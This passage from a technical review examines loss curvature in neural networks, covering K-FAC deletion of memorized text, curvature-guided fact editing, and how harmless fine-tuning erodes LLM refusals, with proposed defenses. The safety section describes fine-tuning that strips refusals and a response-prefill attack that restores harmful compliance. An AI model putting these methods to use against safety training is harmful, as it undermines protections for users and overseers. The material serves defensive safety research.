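The team suggests that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or may need narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. A slightly noisier calculation could produce this error even if the model had never memorized the sum. Logical tasks often have only two or three possible answers, so noise is less likely to change the answer.

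Accuracy on sorting lists of words stayed at 13.6%. Sorting also requires an exact answer, so this result counts against a general loss of precision, but a score that low leaves little room to detect damage. A better test would compare addition with copying on the same large random numbers, which could not have appeared together in training. If both deteriorated equally, the cause would probably be noise.

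### How much curvature adds

Deleting small singular values worked about as well as the K-FAC edit in the 7B model. Their scores differed by two of the 500 test passages and about seven of the 512 quotations, which could easily be chance. In the 1B model, K-FAC did better on the quotations by 12 percentage points, which is too much to attribute to sampling error. The two methods also edited different layers, with the best singular-value edit changing only layer 21, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking rule.

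Singular values and curvature may partly measure the same thing. Weight decay shrinks weights in directions that the training data rarely use, so flat directions tend to have small weights. Merullo and colleagues propose a related explanation, that a matrix's largest singular values line up with the main directions of its inputs, but they didn't test this directly. Measuring how much the subspaces that the two methods delete overlap would help show whether singular values and curvature measure the same thing.

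The team chose the layers by testing rather than by curvature. They tried different groups of up to three layers, with thresholds from 60% to 90%, and used known memorized passages to pick the best combination. The full procedure therefore uses memorization labels, although the deletion step does not. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the company's own explanation of the study, acknowledges this and says that future work might remove the need for such passages. It also calls the edit potentially "heavy-handed".

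General damage to the model might account for part of the effect, because exact recitation of 48 tokens is easier to disrupt than writing plausible text. The singular-value edit does not rule this out, since it is also a targeted deletion. A useful control would delete random components from the same layers until perplexity reached 22.8, then measure recitation.

### Image classifiers with wrong labels

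Image classifiers allow a cleaner test because researchers can choose what the model has to memorize. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet and gave 10% of the images random labels. They then kept 75% of the curvature in the MLP blocks of the first and last layers.

| Model | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given for those images | Accuracy on new images |
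|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Singular-value edit | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The same model trained without wrong labels reached 77.2% on new images, so the K-FAC edit recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. General damage to the model cannot explain this improvement. K-FAC clearly outperformed the singular-value method here, even though both removed the same share of wrong labels.

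Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues tested the idea independently in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026). They computed the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of a small image classifier, which avoids K-FAC's approximation errors, and kept only the top eigenvectors. They trained some networks to memorize 500 images of random noise and others to memorize wrong labels on 10% of the training images.

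In the first layer of the noise-image network, 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on real images, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, both accuracies rose together, so no cutoff could separate the two kinds of image. This supports editing selected layers and means that a flat direction in an arbitrary layer is not necessarily a sign of memorization.

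The separation also depended on which data the team used to compute the Fisher matrix. In one late layer of the wrong-label networks, it was clear when they used only correctly labeled images and much weaker when they included the mislabeled ones. When they ranked directions across the whole network, including the mislabeled images made the separation disappear. Language-model researchers can't easily remove all memorized text before computing K-FAC, although it probably makes up much less than 10% of their sample.

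Bernstein and colleagues also measured how many images contribute to each eigenvector's curvature. If image i contributes cᵢ, the participation ratio for n images is

(Σᵢ cᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ cᵢ²)

The ratio is 1 if all n images contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. In the first layer of the noise-image network, it fell only about tenfold from the sharpest eigenvectors to the flattest. With about 50,000 images, a direction private to one image would have a ratio of around 0.00002. This layer could not hold a private direction for every image anyway, since it has only 432 weights in the standard design. Real images dominated the sharp end of the spectrum and noise images the flat end, as the theory predicts, but mislabeled images contributed in the same proportion throughout.

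Another experiment deleted the sharpest directions of one image at a time. Deleting nine directions for a noise image lowered accuracy on the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, so these images apparently shared directions. Doing the same for a mislabeled image barely affected the other mislabeled images. The idea that each memorized example has its own direction therefore fits mislabeled images better than noise images, even though the participation ratios separated only the noise images.

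The team obtained a related result in a small transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. With few rules in the training data, the model first learned to infer new rules and later lost some of this ability as it memorized the training rules. Keeping only the top eigenvectors in the second MLP block restored about half of the lost ability but worsened performance on the memorized rules. The same edit in the attention part of that block worsened performance on both new and memorized rules.

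They also built a linear model that shows why such edits can remove useful knowledge. Each example has r informative features and d random ones, which act like a barcode that lets the model fit that example's label noise. Removing the barcode weights after training on n examples lowers the expected error on new data by the variance of the label noise times

d / (n − r − d − 1)

With 1,000 examples (n), 10 informative features (r) and 100 barcode features (d), the factor is 0.11. With 500 barcode features, it is 1.02. But an edit based on eigenvalues must first distinguish the barcode features from the informative ones. If the barcode features have variance 1, it can't distinguish an informative feature whose variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is 1.32 in the first case. The edit then removes weak but useful features along with the noise, much as may have happened to rare facts in OLMo-2.

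### Replications and other ranking rules

The classifier experiments support the general idea, but they don't replicate the language-model result. A public project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, aims to replicate it, but lists the original paper's figures as expected results and gives no measurements of its own. In the project's instructions, the user omrifahn also specifies an earlier 1B model than the paper's OLMo-2 version and estimates which layers to edit by scaling down from the 7B model.

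The project's planned comparison is still a good one. It would rank components by

λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ²

instead of by λᵢμⱼ alone. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the quadratic estimate of how much the loss rises when the component is deleted. The original rule ignores the coefficients, so it can delete a flat component whose removal costs more than that of a sharp one.

The new rule should therefore preserve general performance better. If it also left more memorized text intact, that would suggest recitation depends on large coefficients in flat directions. If it removed just as much memorized text with less harm to general performance, the original rule would be deleting large components unnecessarily.

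### Writing new facts into flat directions

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same K-FAC basis to add knowledge. It computes the factors from Wikipedia text for one matrix in each of five MLP blocks, then fine-tunes those matrices on the new facts. At each step it splits the gradient into K-FAC components, sets the sharp components to zero, and updates the weights with the rest.

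The first experiment used a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The network had learned to recognize handwritten digits and was then trained to recognize clothing. Keeping updates out of the Hessian's sharp directions preserved digit recognition well. The exact Gauss-Newton matrix was competitive with the Hessian, and K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close. A rule based only on activations did worse, so the gradient side of the curvature estimate was useful here.

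The main experiment made 3,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows results for ZsRE, a set of factual questions. AlphaEdit is an earlier method that changes weights only along directions in which a layer's inputs have very small components.

| Method | New facts correct, with a question-and-answer prompt | New facts correct, without it | School mathematics | Following instructions |
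|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1% | 2.9% | 73.5% | 69.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 76.0% | 67.9% |

CrispEdit's average score across five general benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 0.8 points, depending on the set of facts. This supports the claim of less than 1% average loss. The *CrispEdit* abstract for the ICML 2026 conference repeats that claim and extends it to tests of removing unsafe behavior. But scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell by three or four points on all three sets of facts, while mathematics scores rose slightly. Both scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests samples of about 200 questions, so changes this small may be noise.

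CrispEdit worked with only a rough estimate of the sharp directions. Computing the K-FAC factors from 100 examples preserved general abilities well, while removing the projection was harmful. General abilities also changed little across thresholds from 50% to 99% of the curvature. CrispEdit's success is therefore weak evidence that K-FAC ranks the flattest directions correctly.

### A test with larger changes

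Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, tested CrispEdit on a harder job: teaching models mathematics or programming from about 100,000 examples. They measured how much general knowledge each model kept, as an average over three benchmarks. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Mathematics | Knowledge after mathematics training | Programming | Knowledge after programming training |
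|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 45.6% | 15.9% | 45.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.0% | 31.7% | 38.5% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with some general text | 36.6% | 42.5% | 40.3% | 40.8% |
| CrispEdit | 36.0% | 36.9% | 39.3% | 40.3% |
| CurvDelta | 34.7% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 44.4% |

CrispEdit lost nearly nine points of knowledge during mathematics training, and during programming training it preserved knowledge no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Its losses were much smaller on Gemma-3-1B, a smaller model from Google. The small losses from 3,000 factual edits therefore don't carry over to every kind of training. Mixing in general text, which needs no curvature estimate, was the best option for mathematics on Llama-2-7B but the second worst for preserving knowledge on Gemma.

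Xiao and colleagues point out that even when the gradient is projected into the flat subspace, the update can leave it, because the Adam optimizer rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose the allowed direction is (1, 3)/√10 and the protected one is (3, −1)/√10. A projected gradient of (1, 3) lies entirely in the allowed direction. If Adam divides each entry by its own typical size, the update becomes (1, 1), and 20% of its squared length lies in the protected direction.

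CurvDelta avoids this by projecting the total weight change instead of the gradient. It also uses a narrower subspace that excludes any component built from a sharp activation or gradient eigenvector. In an unlearning test, projecting only the gradients with the same subspace made the model forget less cleanly and lose more general ability.

That test also provided a control that the OLMo-2 experiments lacked. The team trained a model to forget facts about fictional authors, restricting the training to flat, sharp or random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Training in the flat subspace produced more forgetting and preserved other knowledge. At the highest learning rate, training in the other two subspaces removed more general knowledge and still produced less forgetting of the target facts. Choosing directions by curvature therefore helped beyond the effect of limiting how many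 directions could change.

The quadratic theory was better at ranking settings than at predicting the amount of damage. Settings with a larger predicted change in the model's outputs also had a larger measured change, but the predicted changes were much smaller than the measured ones. A small K-FAC estimate therefore does not guarantee that an edit is safe.

### Whether deletion and writing agree

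Deleting flat components from OLMo-2 cut its GSM8K score by a third, while training Llama-3 in flat directions left its score intact. Both results can hold because the increase in loss depends on the size of the change as well as the curvature. If a component has curvature 0.01 and coefficient 10, deleting it raises the loss by about 0.5, whereas changing the coefficient from 10 to 11 raises it by 0.005. The experiments also used different models, matrices and cutoffs, which may also help explain the difference.

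Both results are consistent with each flat direction affecting only a few inputs. Adding a fact along these directions would then disturb little else, while deleting all of them would remove many narrow skills. But only the deletion result shows that the model was using what those directions contained. Adding a fact shows that they have room for it, which would be true even if the model had stored its original facts elsewhere.

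If flat directions hold many rare facts, writing thousands of new facts there should damage some of the old ones, and broad benchmarks would mostly not detect the damage. One could test this directly by asking a model edited with CrispEdit the rare company-and-executive questions on which the edited OLMo-2 did worst, limited to companies that the new facts don't mention.

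## Curvature and the loss of safety behavior after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples is often enough to break its refusal of harmful requests. Refusal is about as fragile as the arithmetic and fact recall that suffered when researchers deleted flat directions from OLMo-2. Two studies from 2026 offer explanations based on curvature. One presents a theory of how training drifts into sharp directions that refusals depend on, and the other reports Fisher measurements taken before and after the failure.

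A little fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can undo much of a model's safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, after which it complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After about 25 more training steps, on 100 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, it complied with 59.6% of the harmful requests. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained the same way complied with 67.5%.

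Other abilities declined less, but some of the losses were still large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the Qwen model fell from 73.7% to 68.7% and the Llama model from 63.1% to 47.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so the Llama model lost about 42% of its margin above chance.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, even though a random update to the weights should leave them alone. If refusals depend on only 100 directions in a model with 3 billion weights, a random update has, on average, one part in 30 million of its squared length in those directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from this reasoning and argue that training can begin perpendicular to those directions and then curve toward them.

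Let F be the Fisher matrix for the safety behavior at the start of fine-tuning, and let P project onto its k sharpest eigenvectors. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H the Hessian of that loss. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** the k sharpest directions of F each have curvature of at least λ, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to at most a small number ε.
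- **Initial orthogonality:** the part of the gradient in the sharp directions, Pg, has a length of at most ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** the length of F^½PHg is at least γ.

F^½ has the same eigenvectors as F, and its eigenvalues are the square roots of F's, so the squared length of F^½d equals d'Fd. The vector Hg is the rate at which the gradient g changes as the weights move along g.

### Deriving the fourth-power law

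Springer and colleagues treat training as a continuous flow in which the weights move with velocity −g. The acceleration is −H times the velocity, or Hg. After a short time t, the weights have therefore moved by

d(t) = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

If Pg is zero, the first term contributes nothing in the sharp directions, and the drift there is about ½t²PHg. The damage to the safety behavior is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original predictions, approximately ½d'Fd. Substituting the drift gives

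damage ≈ ½‖F^½Pd‖² ≥ ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

The damage grows as γ²t⁴, because the drift grows with the square of time and the damage with the square of the drift. The paper's corollary also multiplies this by λ, but γ as defined already includes the curvature, and the proof's result has no separate factor of λ.

A toy model has two weights, x and y, that both start at zero. Refusals depend only on x, with curvature 100, so the damage to them is 50x². The fine-tuning loss is ½x² + ½(y − 1)² + 0.2xy. Its gradient g at the start is (0, −1), so only y moves at first. But the Hessian H of this loss gives Hg = (−0.2, −1), so after a short training time t, x has drifted to about −0.1t² and the damage is about 0.5t⁴. The damage is 0.00005 at t = 0.1 and 16 times as large at t = 0.2. If the gradient had started with a component along x, the damage would have grown as t², which is faster at first. With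 fourth-power growth, the damage stays very small early on and may look sudden once it becomes visible.

The derivation's strongest assumption is that the original model's probabilities exactly match the desired responses, which makes the slope of the safety loss zero. Springer and colleagues show that it is enough to assume the weaker condition that the damage is at least ½d'Fd minus an error of order ‖d‖³. They also assume smooth functions, short times and plain gradient descent with very small steps, whereas most fine-tuning uses a form of Adam.

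### A gap in the proof

The argument given does not establish the lower bound because its error term is too large. Since d has length about t‖g‖, an error of order ‖d‖³ is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

Part of the argument can be repaired. The divergence is never negative, so along a smooth path through the starting point, the lowest power of t in its expansion must be even. If the initial gradient has exactly zero Fisher curvature, there is no t² term, and the damage starts at t⁴ or later. But the coefficient of t⁴ can be zero even when γ is large. Suppose refusals in the two-weight model depend on x + 0.1y² instead of x, so that the damage is 50(x + 0.1y²)². The Fisher matrix at the start is unchanged, and all three parts of the condition hold with γ = 2. But along the training path, x is about −0.1t² and y is about t, so x and 0.1y² cancel and the t⁴ term disappears.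 Curvature coupling makes fourth-power damage plausible, not "structurally inevitable" as the paper claims.

Springer and colleagues also conclude that projecting updates away from the sharp directions gives only temporary protection. Their theorem concerns training without projection, so it can't establish this. If a defense removes every step's component along a fixed set of sharp directions, Pd stays at zero however strong the coupling is. In the first example, such a defense freezes x and prevents all the damage.

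Projection can also fail because the sensitive direction rotates. In the modified example, the direction rotates as y changes, so a fixed projection that freezes x no longer covers it. Nothing then cancels the 0.1y² term, and the damage grows as 0.5t⁴. Rotation is the stronger argument for updating a defense during training, although the paper treats it only as a correction that weakens its lower bound.

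### Testing the theory with an overlap score

The paper's experiments test whether the safety Fisher matrix has a few dominant directions and whether fine-tuning moves the weights along them. They do not measure γ or how damage grows over time.

For the first test, the team computed gradients on 100 safe responses from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe answers. They compressed each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers by random projection and found that the eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of matrix. One hundred gradients produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of that decline would appear with any 100 responses. Repeating the calculation on 100 ordinary answers would show how much of the decline is specific to safety.

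For the second test, they fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, d'Fd, from the compressed weight changes. A language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
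| Random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca instructions selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all weights were trained, the overlap score was clearly higher for the two kinds of bad advice and the harmful answers than for the first three datasets. It did not clearly distinguish the selected Alpaca instructions, the only harmless-looking data that seriously damaged the Llama model. Mathematics problems had low overlap, yet they made Qwen almost as harmful as risky financial advice did. The score therefore separates kinds of data better than it predicts harm. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm, which the team attributes to new dominant directions that LoRA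 adds to the weights.

The overlap score also grows with the squared length of the weight change, so a model can score higher just because its weights moved further. Dividing by that squared length would show whether the direction matters. Saving the weights at every early step and plotting damage against time on logarithmic axes would test the fourth-power law. A slope of 4 would support curvature coupling, and a slope of 2 would indicate direct overlap from the start.

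### Refusal curvature before and after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured curvature using 100 harmful prompts with refusals from their safety training set and 100 questions with correct answers from SciQ, a set of science questions. For each weight matrix they computed an empirical Fisher matrix and used its largest eigenvalue as a measure of sharpness.

Before the extra safety training, the curvature spectrum was more concentrated for refusals than for science answers. Across all the matrices, the sharpest direction held 49% of the curvature in the top 64 directions for refusals and 27% for science answers. In the next-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%.

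Training on the 10,000 refusals lowered the largest curvature eigenvalues about 100-fold in most layers. Training next on the 100 Alpaca examples flattened the middle layers further, but in the last layer it raised the largest eigenvalue for the MLP down-projection matrix 11.2-fold. In another copy of the model, trained on science questions and then on the same Alpaca examples, the corresponding eigenvalue for science answers rose only 1.2-fold.

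Guo and colleagues conclude that a model still recognizes harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They describe the re-sharpened matrices as the fragile part of this process.

### Confidence and wording as alternative explanations

When the fixed labels are refusals, the size of the empirical Fisher depends on how well the model predicts those refusals. In the earlier two-class example, the empirical Fisher was (1 − p)² for a label with probability p, and the true Fisher was p(1 − p). The prompts came from the model's training set, so it had already been trained to produce these refusals. The probabilities in the following table are invented, but they show how much confidence alone could change the empirical Fisher.

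| Stage | Probability of the refusal token | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After safety training | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.048 |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.029 | 0.14 |

The empirical Fisher falls 100-fold and then rises about 12-fold, close to the measured changes, even though the logits' sensitivity to the weights stays constant. The true Fisher falls about fivefold and then rises threefold. A fall and rise in curvature of this kind would show that the model had learned the refusals and begun to forget them, but the compliance rates already show that.

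However, confidence cannot explain the whole pattern. A change in confidence should scale the curvature of every layer by roughly the same factor, but after the harmless training the middle layers flattened while the last layer sharpened. How the layers affect the output probably changed too.

If the last layer's curvature still rose 11-fold when measured with the true Fisher, the model's predictions would have become much more sensitive to the weights. A rise of about threefold could still come from falling confidence, so researchers should also measure the sensitivity of the logits alone. A simple first check would be to report the average probability of the refusal tokens at each stage. Using harmful prompts from outside the training set would remove the effect of having trained on the same prompts.

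Refusal curvature could be so concentrated because refusals tend to open with the same few words, while answers to science questions mostly use different terms. Similar wording could give refusals similar gradients, and a shared mean gradient produces an outlying eigenvalue, as in Papyan's account of image classes. If 100 gradients of equal length have an average cosine of 0.49 with one another, a single direction accounts for about 49% of their curvature.

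Some evidence suggests that refusal gradients are this similar. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradient for one refusal with the average gradient for 256 harmful prompts and refusals. Across four models, their main directions overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of a common safety signal. But a single model wrote all 256 refusals, and similar phrasing would also produce a high overlap.

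A matched-wording control would show whether the concentration comes from refusal itself or from its phrasing. Researchers could rewrite the refusals in 100 different ways and make every science answer begin with the same sentence. If the gap between 49% and 27% closed or reversed, the concentration would be a property of the phrasing. If the gap remained, there would be stronger evidence that refusal has its own small set of directions. The true Fisher would not settle this question, because prompts that lead to the same opening words can share gradient directions whatever labels one samples.

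### Activation patching and quick recovery

Guo and colleagues have other evidence that the recognition of harm survives. They applied the model's unembedding matrix to the vectors between layers to see which next words scored highest at each layer. After the harmless training, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and went higher.

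They then copied the vector at the position of the first generated word from the safe model into the damaged one, one layer at a time. The effect grew with depth, and copying the last layer's vector restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This last result is nearly automatic because only a normalization and the unembedding matrix follow the last layer, so copying its output almost copies the safe model's answer, wherever in the network the damage occurred. The weaker effects at earlier layers are more informative because they suggest that later computation in the damaged model can override a safe intermediate state. Swapping only the re-sharpened matrices between the two models and counting refusals would test the Fisher result directly.

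Safety behavior also returned quickly. Training on ten refusal examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0% in a model fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without any retraining. In a model given only 256 safety examples beforehand, it reduced compliance from 85.7% to 34.9%. Zhang and colleagues used a single refusal example. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 95.5% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful answers, and ten passes over that example lowered this to 0%. In Mistral and Qwen models, compliance fell from almost 99% to 16.4% and 10.0% respectively, slightly below their levels before the harmful training.

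Such fast recovery is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning erases what a model knows about harm. It is weaker evidence about curvature, since a model might relearn a stock reply quickly whether the relevant directions were sharp or flat.

### Sharp directions or a flattened geometry

The two accounts differ on when the model is sharp. In Springer and colleagues' theory, the safe model already has sharp directions, and moving into them causes the failure. Guo and colleagues found that safety training leaves the model flat and that sharpness returns when the model is fine-tuned on harmless examples. Both could be true, because a model can have little curvature overall and still have most of it in a few directions. But the theory requires this concentration in the safe model, and Guo and colleagues report the 49% share for the model before its extra safety training.

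Under the fourth-power law, if safety training lowered the curvature 100-fold and changed nothing else, the same damage would take about 3.2 times as long, since 3.2⁴ is about 100. Yet after the same 100 Alpaca examples, compliance was 59.6% in the flattened model and 75.4% in the original Llama model. These rates are only a rough guide to the divergence in the theory, but such modest protection would be less surprising if much of the flattening reflected confidence rather than lower sensitivity.

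Guo and colleagues measured curvature only before and after the collapse, so the re-sharpening could be its cause or its result. Computing the true Fisher at each of the 25 or so steps would show whether the last layer sharpens before refusals start to fail.

One of their experiments supports a premise of the theory. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data still raised compliance to 54.6%, compared with 63.4% for random examples. A second selection method gave 70.6%. Avoiding examples that push the model directly toward harmful answers is therefore not enough to preserve safety. However, the experiment measured resemblance to harmful data, which is not the same as overlap with the sharp directions of the safety Fisher.

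Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, appear to contradict the re-sharpening result. They plotted the loss on harmful content over a two-dimensional slice of the weights before and after fine-tuning, and found that the pattern of curvature differed by only 1.46%, compared with 20.37% for general text. However, their measure is based on a correlation, which ignores scale, so a surface that became 11 times as sharp everywhere would show no difference. They also measured the loss on harmful content rather than on refusals.

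Neither account establishes that the sharp directions are specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety-specific directions in the weight changes that safety training produces. They fine-tuned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in the main directions of those weight changes. These restricted updates increased both mathematical ability and harmfulness more than updates restricted to random directions did.

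Ponkshe and colleagues also mixed harmful answers into mathematics training and removed the main directions from the resulting update. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced mathematics scores faster. They conclude that the main directions strongly affect behavior in general. They did not test Fisher eigenvectors, which could behave differently. Comparing the sharpest directions for refusals with those for ordinary instructions would extend their test to curvature.

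### Using curvature to protect refusals

The most direct defense is to penalize changes to weights that matter for safety. Elastic weight consolidation adds

(c/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the fine-tuning loss, where θ* contains the safe model's weights and c sets the strength. Because it uses only the diagonal of F, it ignores interactions. If refusals depend on the sum of two weights, each with Fisher curvature 1, then raising both by 1 costs 2 and raising one while lowering the other costs nothing. With c = 1, the penalty charges 1 for each.

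*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) tested this method and several others designed to prevent forgetting on three model families and three tasks. All of them kept models safer than ordinary fine-tuning did. The best was Dark Experience Replay, which stores safety prompts and the safe model's logits, then penalizes changes to those logits. For a small weight change d, the penalty is proportional to d'J'Jd, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights and J'J is closely related to the Gauss-Newton matrix. Unlike a diagonal Fisher penalty, the replay penalty includes every interaction between weights and remains accurate after large weight changes. A provider that can keep some safety data may therefore have little need to estimate curvature.

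Other defenses use the empirical Fisher. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) penalizes LoRA updates along the Fisher's sharp directions. *SafeAnchor* (2026) protects the eigenvectors that hold 90% of the Fisher's curvature and updates them after the model adapts to each new subject area, which partly addresses the concern about rotating directions. *SafeAnchor* acknowledges that the empirical Fisher is biased and checks that the results hold for different numbers of safety examples, but more examples do not remove the bias. Defenses based on the empirical Fisher also give little protection to the refusals that the model has learned best.

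The label "Fisher" can also be misleading. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) weights its safety penalty by what it calls Fisher information, but it calculates the weights from squared activations, without using gradients. A direction with large activations gets a large weight even if the model's output does not depend on it.

Guo and colleagues tested two methods that don't need a safety Fisher matrix. One is LoRA, and the other is ASAM, which looks for flat regions by computing each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher. These are the shares of harmful requests that models trained on the 10,000 refusals complied with afterwards:

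| Model | Alpaca examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

The team attributes the protection to lower sharpness in the last layers, but a smaller change to the model would also explain it. After 100 examples, the Llama model scored 65.3% on MMLU with LoRA and 47.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, so LoRA preserved general ability as well as refusals. Comparing the methods after weight changes of equal length, or at equal performance on the new task, would help distinguish the two explanations. With 5,000 examples, compliance rose under both methods, so neither gives lasting protection.

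Curvature can also guide repairs after the damage. Bach and colleagues raise the loss on harmful text while limiting the effect on useful text, by moving the weights along

H⁻¹g

where H is now an approximate Hessian built mainly from the useful text and g is the gradient of the loss on harmful text. As in an influence function, this favors flat directions, here those that the useful text hardly depends on. They applied this to the LoRA weights of Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on general instructions. Harmful responses fell from 25.5% to 3.0%, compared with 1.4% before fine-tuning, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 72.4% to 76.5%.

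The repair was much less effective when the researchers supplied the first four tokens of a response that did not refuse. The repaired model then gave harmful answers to 63.0% of requests, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% for the original model.
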